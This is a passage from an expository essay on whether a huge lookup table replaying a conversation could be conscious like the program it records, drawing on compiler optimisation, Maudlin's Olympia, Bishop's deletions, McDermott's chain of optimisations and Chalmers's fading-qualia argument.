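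Energy use raises the same difficulty. Each entry could list the power the program would have drawn, and the machine could run a heater to make up the difference, but only if it otherwise used less power than the program. The thought experiment also sets aside the table's impossible size. Yudkowsky noted in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that a table so large can't run on the same physics as a human being. Anyone who counts every physical effect as output has to take the size into account, and can then tell the table from the program without asking any questions.

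The most thorough test is to inspect the program's memory. Suppose the program prints the full contents of its memory before each reply. Two states with different contents now give different outputs, so we could recover all six states of the even-or-odd program from a long enough table of these printouts. Each entry would describe the mood, but the machine that looked it up would still only be extending a record and finding an entry.

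An engineer could also interfere with the parts. In the two-wheel bell counter, she could turn the right wheel by hand and see what happened at the next press. We could add "turn the right wheel" to the table's inputs and store the results, and the table would then give the right output for a description of her experiment. But the table has no wheel for her to turn, and the maker would have to build that part of the counter to give her one.

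The engineer could open Martha's program and find memories that no conversation could draw out. Finney thought she could not recover such memories from the table. What she found in the program still might not persuade the engineer that it contained feelings, just as a complete scan of a person did not persuade Moravec's alien engineer that the person had them.

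## Code that never affects the output, and entries that are never read

A program whose private states can never affect a reply is doing unnecessary work. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, routinely remove such work. This suggests an answer to Finney's doubt about closemouthed programs. If no conversation could ever reveal a private thought, we could delete the code that produces it and compare the table with the program that remains. This answer is fair only if nothing important disappears along with the code.

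### How a compiler finds idle code

*Code Improvement*, a set of course notes on compilers, gives two criteria for a good optimisation. It should be safe, meaning that the new code does the "same thing" as the old, and profitable, meaning that the new code is smaller or faster. In practice, "the same thing" means the same observable behaviour, which is what the program prints, saves or sends to a device. The compiler may rearrange or discard everything else.

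Some code can be removed because it never runs, such as a line that comes after the instruction to leave a routine. *Idle code* does run, but it doesn't affect the output on any possible input. Compiler writers call it dead code, and they find much of it by *liveness analysis*, which works backwards from the output. A variable is live at some point in a program if a later line may use the value it has there. Suppose a program sets x to 5, then sets x to 3, then prints x. x is live just before the last line but not just before the second, because the second line replaces its value. Nothing uses the 5, so the compiler can delete the first line.

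The even-or-odd program with the private mood repeats four lines for each digit:

| Line | What it does | Uses | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take the next digit | – | digit |
| 2 | switch the parity if the digit is 1 | digit, parity | parity |
| 3 | move the mood on by one, going from 2 back to 0 | mood | mood |
| 4 | report the parity | parity | – |

Basic liveness analysis would keep line 3, because that line uses the old mood on the next pass. A stricter version counts a use only if it contributes to the output. Line 4 uses the parity, which line 2 computes from the old parity and the digit supplied by line 1. The program uses the mood only to compute the next mood, so the compiler can delete line 3, which reduces the program from six states to two.

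Code that affects the output can easily look as if it doesn't. *Code Improvement* gives an example in which a program sets p to 5, makes q point to p's location in memory, sets p to 3, and prints whatever q points to. The second assignment to p looks unnecessary because no later line mentions p, but without it the program would print 5 instead of 3. Similarly, a memory in Martha's program could look unused even though another routine accesses it under a different name.

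The result also depends on what counts as output. A programmer may overwrite a password in memory after the program has finished with it. Because no later line reads the overwritten memory, a compiler may delete the overwriting and leave the password for a thief to find. In the language C, a programmer can mark a variable as "volatile" to stop the compiler from removing uses that only look redundant. John, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, explained in *Compiler optimization side channel* that something else might be reading the variable, often because it is an input or output device. Similarly, the mood would not be idle if the program's output included a printout of its memory.

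No compiler can find all idle code. According to *Code Improvement*, general optimisation is undecidable, which means that no method gives the right answer in every case. Suppose we change the even-or-odd program so that after each digit it also tests whether the next odd number is perfect, that is, equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. If the program ever finds an odd perfect number, it starts reporting its mood. The mood is then idle only if no odd perfect number exists, and mathematicians have tried for centuries to find out whether one does. A compiler that could always recognise idle code could be used to settle this question, and any other question about whether a search ever succeeds. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle all such questions. Compilers therefore keep whatever they can't show to be idle.

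That search needs more and more memory as the numbers grow. A machine with a fixed number of states can't continue it forever, and Moore's method for grouping equivalent states always finishes on such a machine. Martha's program runs on a computer with limited memory, so there is a definite answer to which of her states make no difference to her replies, even if nobody could work it out.

Moore's method also finds private states that have no code of their own. Suppose a programmer numbers the six states of the even-or-odd program and stores all the transitions in a list. After each digit, the program looks up its next number in the list and reports that state's parity. This version is isomorphic to the first one, mood included. But no line handles only the mood, so we couldn't remove it without rewriting code that the program needs for its reports. The same private state can therefore depend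 on idle code in one program and not in another, and Martha's secrets may not be in lines of their own.

### Could a compiler delete a feeling?

Suppose that Martha's secrets do have their own code. Someone who wants to defend the table against Finney's objection could then argue as follows:

1. Deleting idle code changes no output on any possible input.
2. The program's outputs include everything it says about its inner life.
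3. The idle code therefore caused none of those statements.
4. Either the idle code contributes nothing to consciousness, or deleting it can remove an experience while everything the program says about its experience stays the same.
5. The second alternative is unacceptable, because it would allow an optimiser to remove experience without trace. So idle code contributes nothing to consciousness, and the table loses nothing by leaving it out.

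The first two steps are hard to dispute. If the even-or-odd program prints "I have moods that I keep to myself" in response to every question about its feelings, it will still print that after the compiler has deleted the mood, so the sentence was never evidence of a mood.

Step 3 is slightly too strong. Suppose the program drafts an honest answer to "How do you feel?" and then checks it. In mood 0 the draft is "fine", and the program prints it. In the other moods the draft is "sad", and a second routine replaces it with "fine". The mood makes no difference to the reply, but it does help to cause it, because it determines whether the second routine replaces the draft. People who hide a feeling often do something similar. Step 3 should therefore say only that the hidden state made no difference to any of the program's statements. Step 4 still follows, because a program without the mood would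 say the same things.

Step 5 is the weak point. Imagine that Martha's computer also runs a second conscious program, Nell. Nell receives everything the visitor types, thinks about it and composes an answer, but her answers are not sent to the screen. Her code is idle because it affects nothing the visitor could ever see, and a good enough compiler would delete all of it. If step 5 is right, Nell was never conscious. But she would have been conscious if her answers had been sent to the screen, even though her processing would have been exactly the same. It is hard to believe that her consciousness depends on a connection that only carries her answers to the screen.

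A functionalist who thinks consciousness depends on inner organisation should therefore accept that a compiler could remove an experience without the visitor noticing. This is no stranger than switching off a conscious computer in a locked room. An engineer could still detect the deletion by comparing the two programs. An input-output functionalist can still say that the machine has only whatever mind its replies express, but someone with that view already thought the table was conscious and didn't need this argument.

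The argument does show that we can't learn anything about a program's idle states from its reports, whether or not those states involve experience. We have good reason to think the mood counter feels nothing, but that is because it only counts to three, not because it is idle. Nell's code is just as idle, and it does everything a conscious program does.

The blog post *Consciousness vs. efficiency* calls code fully conscious if it remembers everything it does. A programmer can make such code faster by having it forget most of the details and recover them only when someone needs them. From outside, it looks as if the fully conscious version is running at the higher speed. In this sense, programmers remove consciousness all the time without changing what the user sees, which makes the second alternative in step 4 seem quite ordinary. But remembering every step is not the same as having a feeling,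 so the post doesn't settle whether an optimiser could remove a feeling.

Even if the argument worked, it would remove only one obstacle to Moravec's isomorphism. With its mood removed, the even-or-odd program has two states, but its table for three digits still has 15 nodes. Liveness analysis won't shorten the table in the same way, because every lookup uses the whole record of past inputs. The order of the digits never affects a report, but we would have to compare the table's entries to discover this.

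### The entries that nobody reads

The table also has *dormant parts*, which do nothing on a given run but would have been used had the inputs differed. In the table for three digits, each run uses three of the 14 replies. With a horizon of twenty digits, a run uses 20 of 2,097,150, or about one in 105,000. An hour's conversation with Martha's table uses about fifty of McDermott's 10^17,500 entries.

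If we removed every dormant entry, the conversation would go exactly as before. The remaining entries would amount to a playback, like the one in Corbin's argument of April 2001, where a mechanical arm lays prepared pictures on a Game of Life board. Corbin compared this to a television re-creation of torture. He thought watching one raises no serious moral problem because the set only emits patterns of light, and that confusing it with real torture would do a disservice to people who really suffer. He also thought the question would matter in practice, since people who had copied their minds into computers might have to decide how much repeating an experience was worth.

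Corbin admitted that a playback is not the complete table. To extend his argument from the playback to the table, he needed to show that unread entries do not affect what the table experiences. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had already designed a machine to test this sort of claim.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asked, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He used the answer to argue that the following three claims can't all be true:

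- Running a suitable program on suitable data is enough to produce a conscious experience, such as a toothache.
- A system can have that experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- What a system experiences over a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

Maudlin called the third claim the supervenience thesis. It implies that placing an inert object near a machine can't create or destroy a toothache if the object never interacts with the machine.

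His machine takes four steps to build:

1. Start with Klara, a machine that already runs the conscious program. Maudlin imagined her as clockwork, but her materials don't matter. Her memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.
2. Run Klara through the steps that give her a toothache and note which trough she visits at each step. Then put the troughs in that order and give her a map, so that she can still find them. If she visits one trough twice, add another trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
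3. Replace Klara with an arm that travels along the row once. It has a hose to fill the troughs that Klara would have filled, and it pulls the plugs on those she would have emptied.
4. Put a float in each trough, at the level that the water should have when the arm arrives. Connect each float by a chain to a spare copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds still in the state that Klara had reached at that step. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, so that the spare Klara takes over and the arm stops. One more copy waits at the end of the row to carry on from there.

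After the third step, the arm makes the same changes to the troughs as Klara did, in the same order, but it would do so whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin considered this a trivial computation at best, so by the second claim it produces no toothache.

The fourth step completes the machine, which Maudlin named Olympia. She responds correctly to any contents of the troughs, so she is running the program, and by the first claim she has a toothache. But if the troughs start with the original data, no float moves, so the spare Klaras stay still and the arm does exactly what it did without them. In that case, adding them leaves the physical activity unchanged, so by the third claim it leaves the experience unchanged too, which contradicts what the other two claims imply.

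In July 1999, Christopher Maloney, a member of the Everything List, worked out a small version. His Klara computes NAND, a logical operation whose result is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. She has two memory cells, and she leaves the result in the first and 0 in the second. For the inputs 0 and 1, she visits the first cell for one step, the second for two, and the first again for two. The row therefore has five troughs, with pipes connecting the first, fourth and fifth, and another pipe connecting the second and third. The arm drains the third trough, which also empties the second, and then fills the fifth, which also fills the first and fourth. This leaves 1 and 0, which is correct. The arm would leave 1 and 0 whatever the inputs were, which is wrong only when both are 1. In that case, the first float would rise and start a spare Klara, which would compute the right answer.

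Maudlin expected people to reply that attaching so much machinery must change the physical activity, so he described two smaller changes. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare Klara without touching them. The spare Klaras would jam if they started, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and her toothache should be gone. In the second, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. The toothache should then suddenly stop, although the moving parts have not changed.

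Maudlin also described a pinball machine. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons. The pins would have mattered if we had launched the ball differently, but this doesn't mean they took part in what happened. He made the same point about brains. Suppose two recordings of every neuron in someone's brain match exactly, but between them a surgeon cut a connection that the brain didn't use on either occasion. Maudlin thought scientists would rightly infer the same experience both times, whereas someone who identifies consciousness with running a program would have to worry that there was no experience the second time.

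Maudlin allowed that having the right computational structure might be necessary for consciousness, but thought it can't be sufficient. He didn't argue that machines can't be conscious, and he rejected the idea that windmills and beer cans are obviously the wrong materials for a mind. He added that if a system needs a certain program to be intelligent, its physical activity must directly support its ability to respond to other inputs. In Olympia, the arm is the active part, while separate parts, the spare Klaras, provide the responses to other inputs.

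The table resembles Olympia in that nearly all of its ability to answer other remarks comes from entries that do nothing during the conversation. But its active part responds to input more than Olympia's arm does. If the visitor types a different remark, the same lookup routine finds a different entry, and no spare machine has to take over. Someone who accepts Maudlin's last condition could say that the table partly meets it, because the table's activity responds to the visitor's words, though whether the replies make sense depends on the stored entries.

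### Marchal's broken machine

According to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a summary of Maudlin's paper for the Everything List, Bruno Marchal had independently found a similar argument in 1988. On the list he described a machine that breaks down but does the right thing anyway. Finney restated this case more simply in *Re:implementation* (1999). A computer running a conscious program has a weak part that occasionally makes it behave at random for a while before the fault corrects itself. During one such failure, its random behaviour happens to match, step for step, what the program would have done.

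Finney agreed that the computer isn't running the program during the failure, because it would have done the wrong thing if its input had been different. But he didn't think we should trust our intuitions about the example, because even a twentieth of a second of thought would involve many billions of neural firings, and getting them all right by chance is so unlikely.

Marchal then added a repair circuit that acts only if the broken machine takes a wrong step. During the lucky failure the machine never takes one, so the circuit stays inactive. But the circuit would let the system respond correctly to any input, so the system counts as running the program. The inactive circuit then appears to determine whether the system is conscious.

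Finney noticed that the circuit can recognise a wrong step only if something has calculated the right one, either beforehand or at the same time. The program's thoughts have therefore already occurred elsewhere, or are occurring there now. He thought the only remaining question was how many times they occur, and he doubted that the number makes any difference to the thinker. The same is true of the table recorded from Martha's program.

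Finney then made the difficulty worse by supposing that the repairs are the job of a robot that would have to order a new part. A fire at a factory in India destroys the only supply, so the robot could no longer do the repair. The computer on the other side of the world would then lose consciousness during its lucky failure, even though the robot was never going to be needed. Finney thought it was logically consistent to accept this, but that our intuitions about consciousness become highly suspect at that point.

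Unread entries raise a similar problem for the table. Suppose someone misprints the reply Martha would give if a visitor typed the alphabet backwards, and no visitor ever does. If consciousness required every unread entry to be correct, this one misprint would mean that the table was not conscious in any of its conversations. That is hard to believe, and a defender of the table should probably say that a system can be conscious while responding wrongly to some inputs, as people do.

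### What the machine would have done

Most defenders of computation reply to Maudlin by rejecting his third claim. They say that what a machine computes depends on both what it does and what it would do on other inputs. Chalmers included this in his criterion by requiring a system to make the right transitions reliably. A toy calculator with a 5 painted on its screen shows the same answer to 2 + 3 as a working calculator, but it isn't adding, even if 2 + 3 is the only sum anyone ever tries.

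Jacques Mallah, another member of the Everything List, also said in the exchange Finney quoted that a stationary object is still part of the system and that the computation may depend on its position and properties. Maloney made the same point with his NAND machine. You can't tell from the arm and the five troughs alone that the machine computes NAND. It does so when the spare machines are attached, but when they are blocked it runs a different program, which sets the first cell to 1 and the second to 0 if the inputs are 0 and 1, and otherwise stops. So two machines can go through identical physical activity and perform different computations.

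The NAND example shows that computation depends on dormant parts. Maudlin would agree, because his own argument relies on this, but he denied that dormant parts could affect an experience such as a toothache. Maloney still needed to show that consciousness depends on them too. He thought his strongest argument was that if consciousness is computational and physical things can compute, then physical things can be conscious. But Maudlin was arguing against the premise that consciousness is computational, so Maloney can't assume it here.

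Maloney also complained that Olympia contains information about one run, because her builder arranged the troughs to match it. He thought this was almost as bad as saying that a rock passes through a series of "states" just by sitting on a table, which Maudlin had ruled out. The comparison isn't exact, because Olympia's arm does move and change the troughs. But anyone who distrusts Olympia for this reason has as much reason to distrust the history table, which consists entirely of recorded runs.

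Marchal answered Maloney that if an inactive block matters to consciousness only because of what would have happened otherwise, then consciousness belongs to the whole set of possible computations and not to one physical run. He accepted that conclusion, and in 2009 he was still arguing that consciousness is not related to physical activity at all. He and Maudlin agree that consciousness can't both consist in computation and depend only on physical activity, but Maudlin rejected the first claim and Marchal the second. Maloney's position lies between theirs, since he thought that consciousness depends on a physical system, including its motionless parts.

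Other philosophers have tried to keep both computation and activity. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argued that Maudlin had misunderstood the difference between an algorithm for a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible. Colin Klein, who called the difficulty the Superfluous Structure Problem, argued that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. The rusty chain and the factory fire then make no difference, because they don't affect the material doing the computing. On Klein's view, a table that fails after its hundred-year horizon could also have been running the program before then. But its material would still have to go through the right changes, and the only things that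 change in the table are the growing record and the entry that the routine is reading.

### Bishop's deletions

Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) argues against the idea that consciousness depends on what a machine would have done in other circumstances. One of its examples is Turing's wheel, a machine with three positions and a lever. If we know that nobody will touch the lever, the wheel's rules reduce to the sequence of positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter that goes up by one each second can match this sequence if we read 1 and 4 as position 1, 2 and 5 as position 2, and 3 and 6 as position 3. Chalmers would object that the counter isn't doing what the wheel does, because it can't respond if someone holds the lever.

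Bishop replied with a thought experiment about two robots. The first runs a program of the kind that Chalmers thinks is sufficient for consciousness. It is looking at a red square, and its input never changes during the experiment. We make the second robot from the first by deleting, one at a time, the paths its program would have taken on other inputs, until it can only run through one fixed sequence of states.

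We can do the same to the wheel, whose transition table has six entries. If the lever stays free, the wheel uses only the three "run" entries. If we delete the "hold" entry for position 1, the lever no longer works there, but the wheel turns as before. If we also delete the other two "hold" entries, the lever does nothing and the wheel is a simple clock.

Throughout the deletions, the first robot goes through the same states and keeps reporting a red square. If the second robot doesn't experience red, the experience must have faded or stopped during the deletions. But each deletion removes only a path the robot wasn't going to take. Bishop found it implausible that such a path could affect what the robot sees, and he concluded that the two robots have the same experience. If so, a simple counter could have that experience too, and Bishop took this to show that running a program can't explain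 experience.

Bishop's argument resembles a well-known bad argument, which Corbin warned about in his playback message, that no collection of atoms is intelligent because one atom isn't and adding one more can never make the difference. Chalmers could say that many small deletions, each harmless, might together remove an experience. But we could delete all the unused paths at once and the robot would still go through the same sequence of states, so a supporter of Chalmers has to say that unused paths matter, either singly or together.

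Bishop's method is based on Chalmers's own thought experiment, in which chips replace a brain's neurons one by one. Chalmers objected that a brain made of chips still responds to its input, whereas the second robot "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied by supposing that the first robot loses the connection between its camera and the memory that stores each picture, so that the memory always holds a red square. The robot would then report red whatever was in front of it, just like the second robot. He thought it was clear that losing sensitivity to the input could not by itself affect the experience.

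The broken camera supports Bishop's argument less than he needed. The robot no longer responds to the room, but the rest of its program still responds to the picture in its memory. If an engineer changed the stored square to blue, the robot would report blue. A dreaming person has also lost most contact with the room, while the parts of the brain still affect one another. The second robot has lost this internal sensitivity too. Chalmers can say that experience depends on it, but he would still have to explain why it matters on a run where nothing tests it.

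*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk about Bishop's paper, presents his case as a dilemma. If a system can compute without the right causal connections, then what it computes depends too much on the observer for any law about consciousness to rely on it. If computing does require those connections, then the explanation of consciousness must include what would have happened on other inputs, which Bishop's robots are meant to rule out.

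Deleting the unread entries from Martha's table in the same way would leave a playback. If Finney was right that only the complete table represents the full complexity of the program, and this complexity is what makes a system conscious, then entries that are never read help to make the table conscious. If Bishop is right, the playback is as conscious as the complete table.

An isomorphism between two state machines has to match every transition, including those neither machine makes in a given run, so unused entries affect whether the table is isomorphic to the program. But if consciousness depends only on activity, an isomorphism would not be enough to show that the table is conscious. If we deleted the paths that Martha's program doesn't use in an hour's conversation, there would still be a long series of steps between each remark and her reply, in which she remembers her sister or thinks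 of red and settles on blue. If we deleted the table's unused entries, it would only add each remark to its record and print the next of fifty stored replies.

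## Turning the program into the table step by step

An optimiser could turn Martha's program into her table gradually, by computing a little more of each reply in advance. If every change is one programmers already make, it is hard to say which would end her consciousness. McDermott based his defence of the table on a chain of such changes.

### McDermott's ground rules

In his reply to Block, McDermott used Block's Aunt Bertha as the person whose conversation the table reproduces, and set three rules for the argument.

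The table has to be exhaustive. Suppose a visitor types that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A programmer would want to store the name in a slot and use the same later replies for Pradeep, Fred and Michio. McDermott forbids this because a program with slots is no longer just a table, and because he doubts that such tricks could greatly reduce the number of nodes from 10^17,500.

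The table must not be filled in by people acting out the conversations. If an actor at another keyboard answers as Aunt Bertha, the actor is taking the test instead of the machine. Suppose 10^367 actors, one for each remark the visitor could type next, all record their answers before the visitor types. The visitor is still talking to actors, with a short delay. With 10^734 actors the recordings can stay two remarks ahead, and with 10^1101 they can stay three ahead. With enough actors, they can cover the whole tree. McDermott saw no length of delay that would stop the replies from being the actors' own. Ned Block (2010) insisted in an online comment that using live, intelligent people was the point, because it shows that a machine can respond intelligently to everything and still have "the intelligence of a juke-box".

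Finally, both sides must grant that a computer model might account for everything in a human mind except felt experience. If no such model is possible, McDermott was willing to call any program that passed the test unintelligent, essentially because no such program could exist.

He therefore needed a table that no person had written, and he got one by optimising the model.

### A five-line program becomes a table

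We can try his method on a small program that reads two numbers, one at a time, and after each one prints the square of the total so far:

1. Set the total to 0.
2. Read a number, either 1 or 2, and add it to the total.
3. Work out the square by starting from 0 and adding the total as many times as the total itself.
4. Print the square.
5. Go back to line 2, unless that was the second number.

If a visitor types 1 and then 2, the program prints 1 and then 9. It does six additions on the way, two to keep the total and four to work out the squares. The optimiser now makes five changes:

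1. Unroll the loop, by writing lines 2 to 4 out twice and deleting line 5.
2. Anticipate the input. After each line that reads a number, test whether the number was 1 or 2, and write a separate copy of everything that follows for each case.
3. Precompute the replies. In the copy that runs after a 1 and then a 2, the total can only be 3, so the optimiser works out the square itself and leaves just "print 9". It does the same in the other copies.
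4. Delete the total, because no remaining line uses it.
5. Merge the tests, so that the program checks both numbers together instead of checking the second inside the copy for the first.

The result is a history table:

| Numbers so far | Print |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 9 |
| 2, 1 | 9 |
| 2, 2 | 16 |

The visitor sees no difference at any stage. Unrolling the loop and anticipating the input leave all six additions in place, and precomputing removes them. The program had the same total after 1 then 2 as after 2 then 1, but the table has a separate entry for each order, so these changes preserve the program's behaviour but not its states.

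McDermott quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who argued that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. He replied that we should compare a person with the whole table, not with the lookup routine. That is a good reply to the complaint that the routine understands nothing, but the additions still no longer happen when the visitor types.

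### The same changes on Aunt Bertha

McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha is also a loop. On each pass it reads a remark, reacts to it using a store of beliefs, and updates the store. The loop could run forever, so McDermott adds a limit on the time left. This limit falls with every exchange, so every branch ends within the hour. The optimiser makes a copy of the program for each of the 10^367 possible remarks. In each copy it works out the reply and the new beliefs, then repeats the process for the next remark.

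The beliefs disappear in the same way as the total. At the start, the store contains the name of Bertha's husband, Herb. By the end, "Herb" appears as a reply in a huge number of branches, and no line reads from the store. McDermott proved that the resulting list of tests is isomorphic to the table, but not that the original model is isomorphic to either.

Compilers routinely make some of these changes, such as unrolling loops and working out constants in advance. McDermott himself added the step of anticipating the input, and he admitted that branching in 10^367 ways would be a crazy optimisation anywhere that space and time are limited.

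He then asked at what point the intelligent program would stop being intelligent. Since its abilities never change, he saw no plausible point and concluded that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the model, including memories. The table can remember that someone asked it three arithmetic questions, although it can't remember looking up the answers, just as people don't remember the signals that pass between parts of their brains.

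McDermott did not extend this to felt experience, which he had set aside at the start. He allowed that even the model might lack it, though the model would behave as if it were conscious either way. Someone who starts with a conscious program can use his chain of steps to ask where the consciousness would end, but his argument about beliefs is harder to apply to consciousness. He expected critics to say that the optimiser replaces real thoughts with mere dispositions to behave. Behaviourists had failed to define beliefs as dispositions, he said, because their lists of relevant behaviour went on too long and kept mentioning other mental states. But only a finite number of things can happen in a one-hour conversation, so a vast but finite list of replies can cover everything that Bertha's belief about Herb would lead her to type.

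Even for beliefs, such a list leaves out the stored fact that makes the replies agree. If an engineer changes "Herb" to "Harold" in the model's store, every reply that depends on the name changes. In the table, she would have to find and edit each reply separately. McDermott thought that the states of the table and the model differ in the details of their causal role but not in kind. This looks like a difference in kind, since one stored fact explains a great many of the model's replies and no such fact explains the table's. The list is even less adequate for experience, because it could include everything Bertha would type about her headache and we still wouldn't know whether her head hurt.

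### Ever larger tables in the Game of Life

In a message of 3 August 1999, Finney described a chain that works from the inside of a program outwards, and he credited Moravec's *Mind Children* with a similar idea. It starts with a conscious program running on a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells like the Game of Life. Programmers sometimes speed up such grids with local lookup tables. If the pattern in some region is already in the table, the computer updates the whole region at once and may skip many steps. Otherwise it calculates the result step by step and may store it for next time.

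Finney imagined these tables covering larger and larger regions until there is essentially one huge table. Anyone who thinks the original was conscious and the final table isn't has to explain at what point consciousness would disappear, and whether it would do so gradually or suddenly.

The Game of Life shows how fast the tables grow. *HashLife* (Erickson, 2024) gives its rules: a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. Each cell has eight neighbours, so its next state depends on nine cells, which can form 2^9 patterns. A larger block determines only the future of its centre, because the cells near its edge also depend on cells outside it.

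| Block | Entries in a full table | Result of one lookup | Single-cell updates replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 2^9 = 512 | 1 cell, one generation later | 1 |
| 4 by 4 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 4 cells, one generation later | 4 |
| 8 by 8 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 16 cells, two generations later | 32 |
| 16 by 16 | 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77 | 64 cells, four generations later | 256 |

From 4 by 4 upwards, each doubling of the block's width lets one lookup do eight times as much work. Tables also grow when each cell holds more information. According to a cellular automata manual on the website Fourmilab, if each of the nine cells held eight bits instead of one, even the smallest table would need a "crippling" 2^72 entries.

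The larger tables also skip intermediate patterns. A glider returns to its original shape every four generations, one cell further along a diagonal. With the 16 by 16 table, it moves there in one step, and the three shapes in between never appear on the board. If a conscious program were running on this board, some of the patterns that made up its thinking would be missing too.

Programmers do use this method, although nobody fills in the 8 by 8 table. Gosper (1984) described a program, now known as HashLife, that stores results only for the blocks it meets. Erickson explains that it works out the future of a large block from 13 blocks of half the width, reusing the old result for any that have come up before. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes using this method to run a pattern that starts with 52 live cells for many trillions of generations. It would be strange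 if a mind on the board disappeared whenever the computer reused a stored result for a small block. Finney's chain is therefore quite persuasive when the blocks are small.

At the large end, the series doesn't quite reach Martha's table. If a visitor types remarks while the board is running, a table that covers the whole board must still supply a complete new board after each exchange, for use with the next remark, so it is a transition table with very long steps. To get a history table, someone must also discard the board and keep only the remarks, as McDermott did when he discarded Bertha's beliefs. Finney's own example avoided this problem because all of its input was on a tape before the machine started.

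### Chips that keep the connections

The best-known argument from gradual replacement is about brains. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used it to support his view that experience depends only on organisation, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

In Chalmers's example, he is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, while silicon chips replace his neurons one at a time. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Suppose that the system made entirely of chips would experience nothing. Then either a single replacement ends the experience all at once, which would be a sudden jump unlike anything else in the laws of nature, or the experience fades gradually. If it fades, someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers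 calls Joe, has only a tepid pink experience while he says and believes that he is seeing bright red. Joe is rational and his mind works as well as anybody's, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the experience probably doesn't fade.

A second version is about experiences that change instead of disappearing. Suppose the all-chip system would see blue where Chalmers sees red. Somewhere along the chain, two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts must have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the chip version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original. Each time someone flipped the switch, his experience would change between red and blue, but he would notice nothing, because the rest of his brain would carry on as before. Chalmers found this even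 harder to believe than Joe's case.

Chalmers's conclusion does cover tables small enough to replace a single neuron. He required only that each chip respond as the neuron did, so a chip could look up its responses in a table. The difficulty starts when one table replaces two neurons that send signals to each other, because those signals then stop. Chalmers's chain never removes such interactions. He replaced the neurons with tiny people, then had them take over one another's jobs until one clerk did everything. The clerk still kept a written record of the state of every part, and the records had to depend on one another as the neurons had.

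As the tables grow, they replace this organisation, and the argument about Joe is much weaker without it. Chalmers accepted that experience fades in ordinary life, for example as we fall asleep. He didn't find that strange, because our functioning fades too and we stop believing that we are wide awake. As tables replace more of a brain, its inner workings also change at every step, even though its behaviour stays the same. A half-replaced Joe would still say "bright red". But if having a belief depends on inner organisation as well as behaviour, his belief might fade along with his experience, and nobody would be left with a false belief about a bright red uniform.

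The switch works better for tables. Suppose a table replaces a tenth of Martha's program and sends the other nine tenths exactly the signals they would have received anyway. If flipping the switch changed what she experienced, the nine tenths that still worked normally would not register the change. That is nearly as hard to believe as Chalmers's own case, and it gives us some reason to think that a modest table inside a working mind doesn't change its experience. But the argument needs a large part of the program to remain intact, so that Martha could be expected to notice a change. Chalmers would not replace more than about a quarter at once, in case the switch created a new person. As tables replace more of the program, less of Martha remains to notice anything, and none of her remains once a single table replaces the whole program.

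Chalmers's principle is also about what can happen under the actual laws of nature. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws that allow only neurons and similar cells to support the organisation that consciousness needs. The humongous table can't exist under the actual laws, so the principle would have to be extended to apply to it, even if the table had kept the program's organisation.

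### Small steps and large differences

The chain from program to table can go wrong in the same way as the atom-by-atom argument that Corbin warned about. Corbin used the physicist Frank Tipler's upper limit of 10^54 for the number of states a brain goes through in a few minutes. If each link in a chain replaced one of these states with a stored result, the chain would eventually replace all the states, even though no single link would seem to matter.

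The chain works equally well in reverse. Block could start from the table, which he was sure had no thoughts, and undo the optimiser's changes one at a time. If there is no step toward the table at which intelligence plausibly ends, there is no step back at which it plausibly begins, so the original program was never intelligent either. At most, the chain shows that the program and the table are either both intelligent or both unintelligent. McDermott reached his conclusion by being more confident that the program was intelligent than Block was that the table was not.

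Chalmers had to answer a similar complaint, that his argument was like proving that one grain of sand is a heap by taking grains away from a heap. He replied that he had allowed for a gradual change and rejected it separately, because Joe would have to be wrong about everything. McDermott asks where in his chain the mental states would disappear, but he has no equivalent of Joe to show what would be wrong with losing them gradually.

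Experience could even disappear by degrees without getting dimmer. Suppose the optimiser precomputes Martha's replies one exchange at a time, starting with the first. After ten rounds, the first ten replies come from a table. The program then starts up with the beliefs it would have had by then and thinks about the eleventh remark in the usual way. In a conversation of fifty exchanges, each round removes a fiftieth of the thinking that happens while the visitor is there. Someone who believes that lookup isn't enough for experience can say that Martha's experience gets shorter each time. No single round ends her consciousness, but after fifty rounds none is left. She is never in Joe's position, because whenever the program is running she is right about what she is experiencing.

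This gives the table's critics an answer to McDermott's question. They can say that unrolling a loop and merging tests do no harm, because the program still works out its replies, but that precomputing gradually removes consciousness. A critic who thinks consciousness depends on how certain parts affect one another can reply to Finney in a similar way. On this view, a table that fits inside one of those parts is harmless, and consciousness starts to disappear when a table spans several of them. Nobody knows which parts those are, or therefore how large such a table would be, but this doesn't show that size makes no difference.

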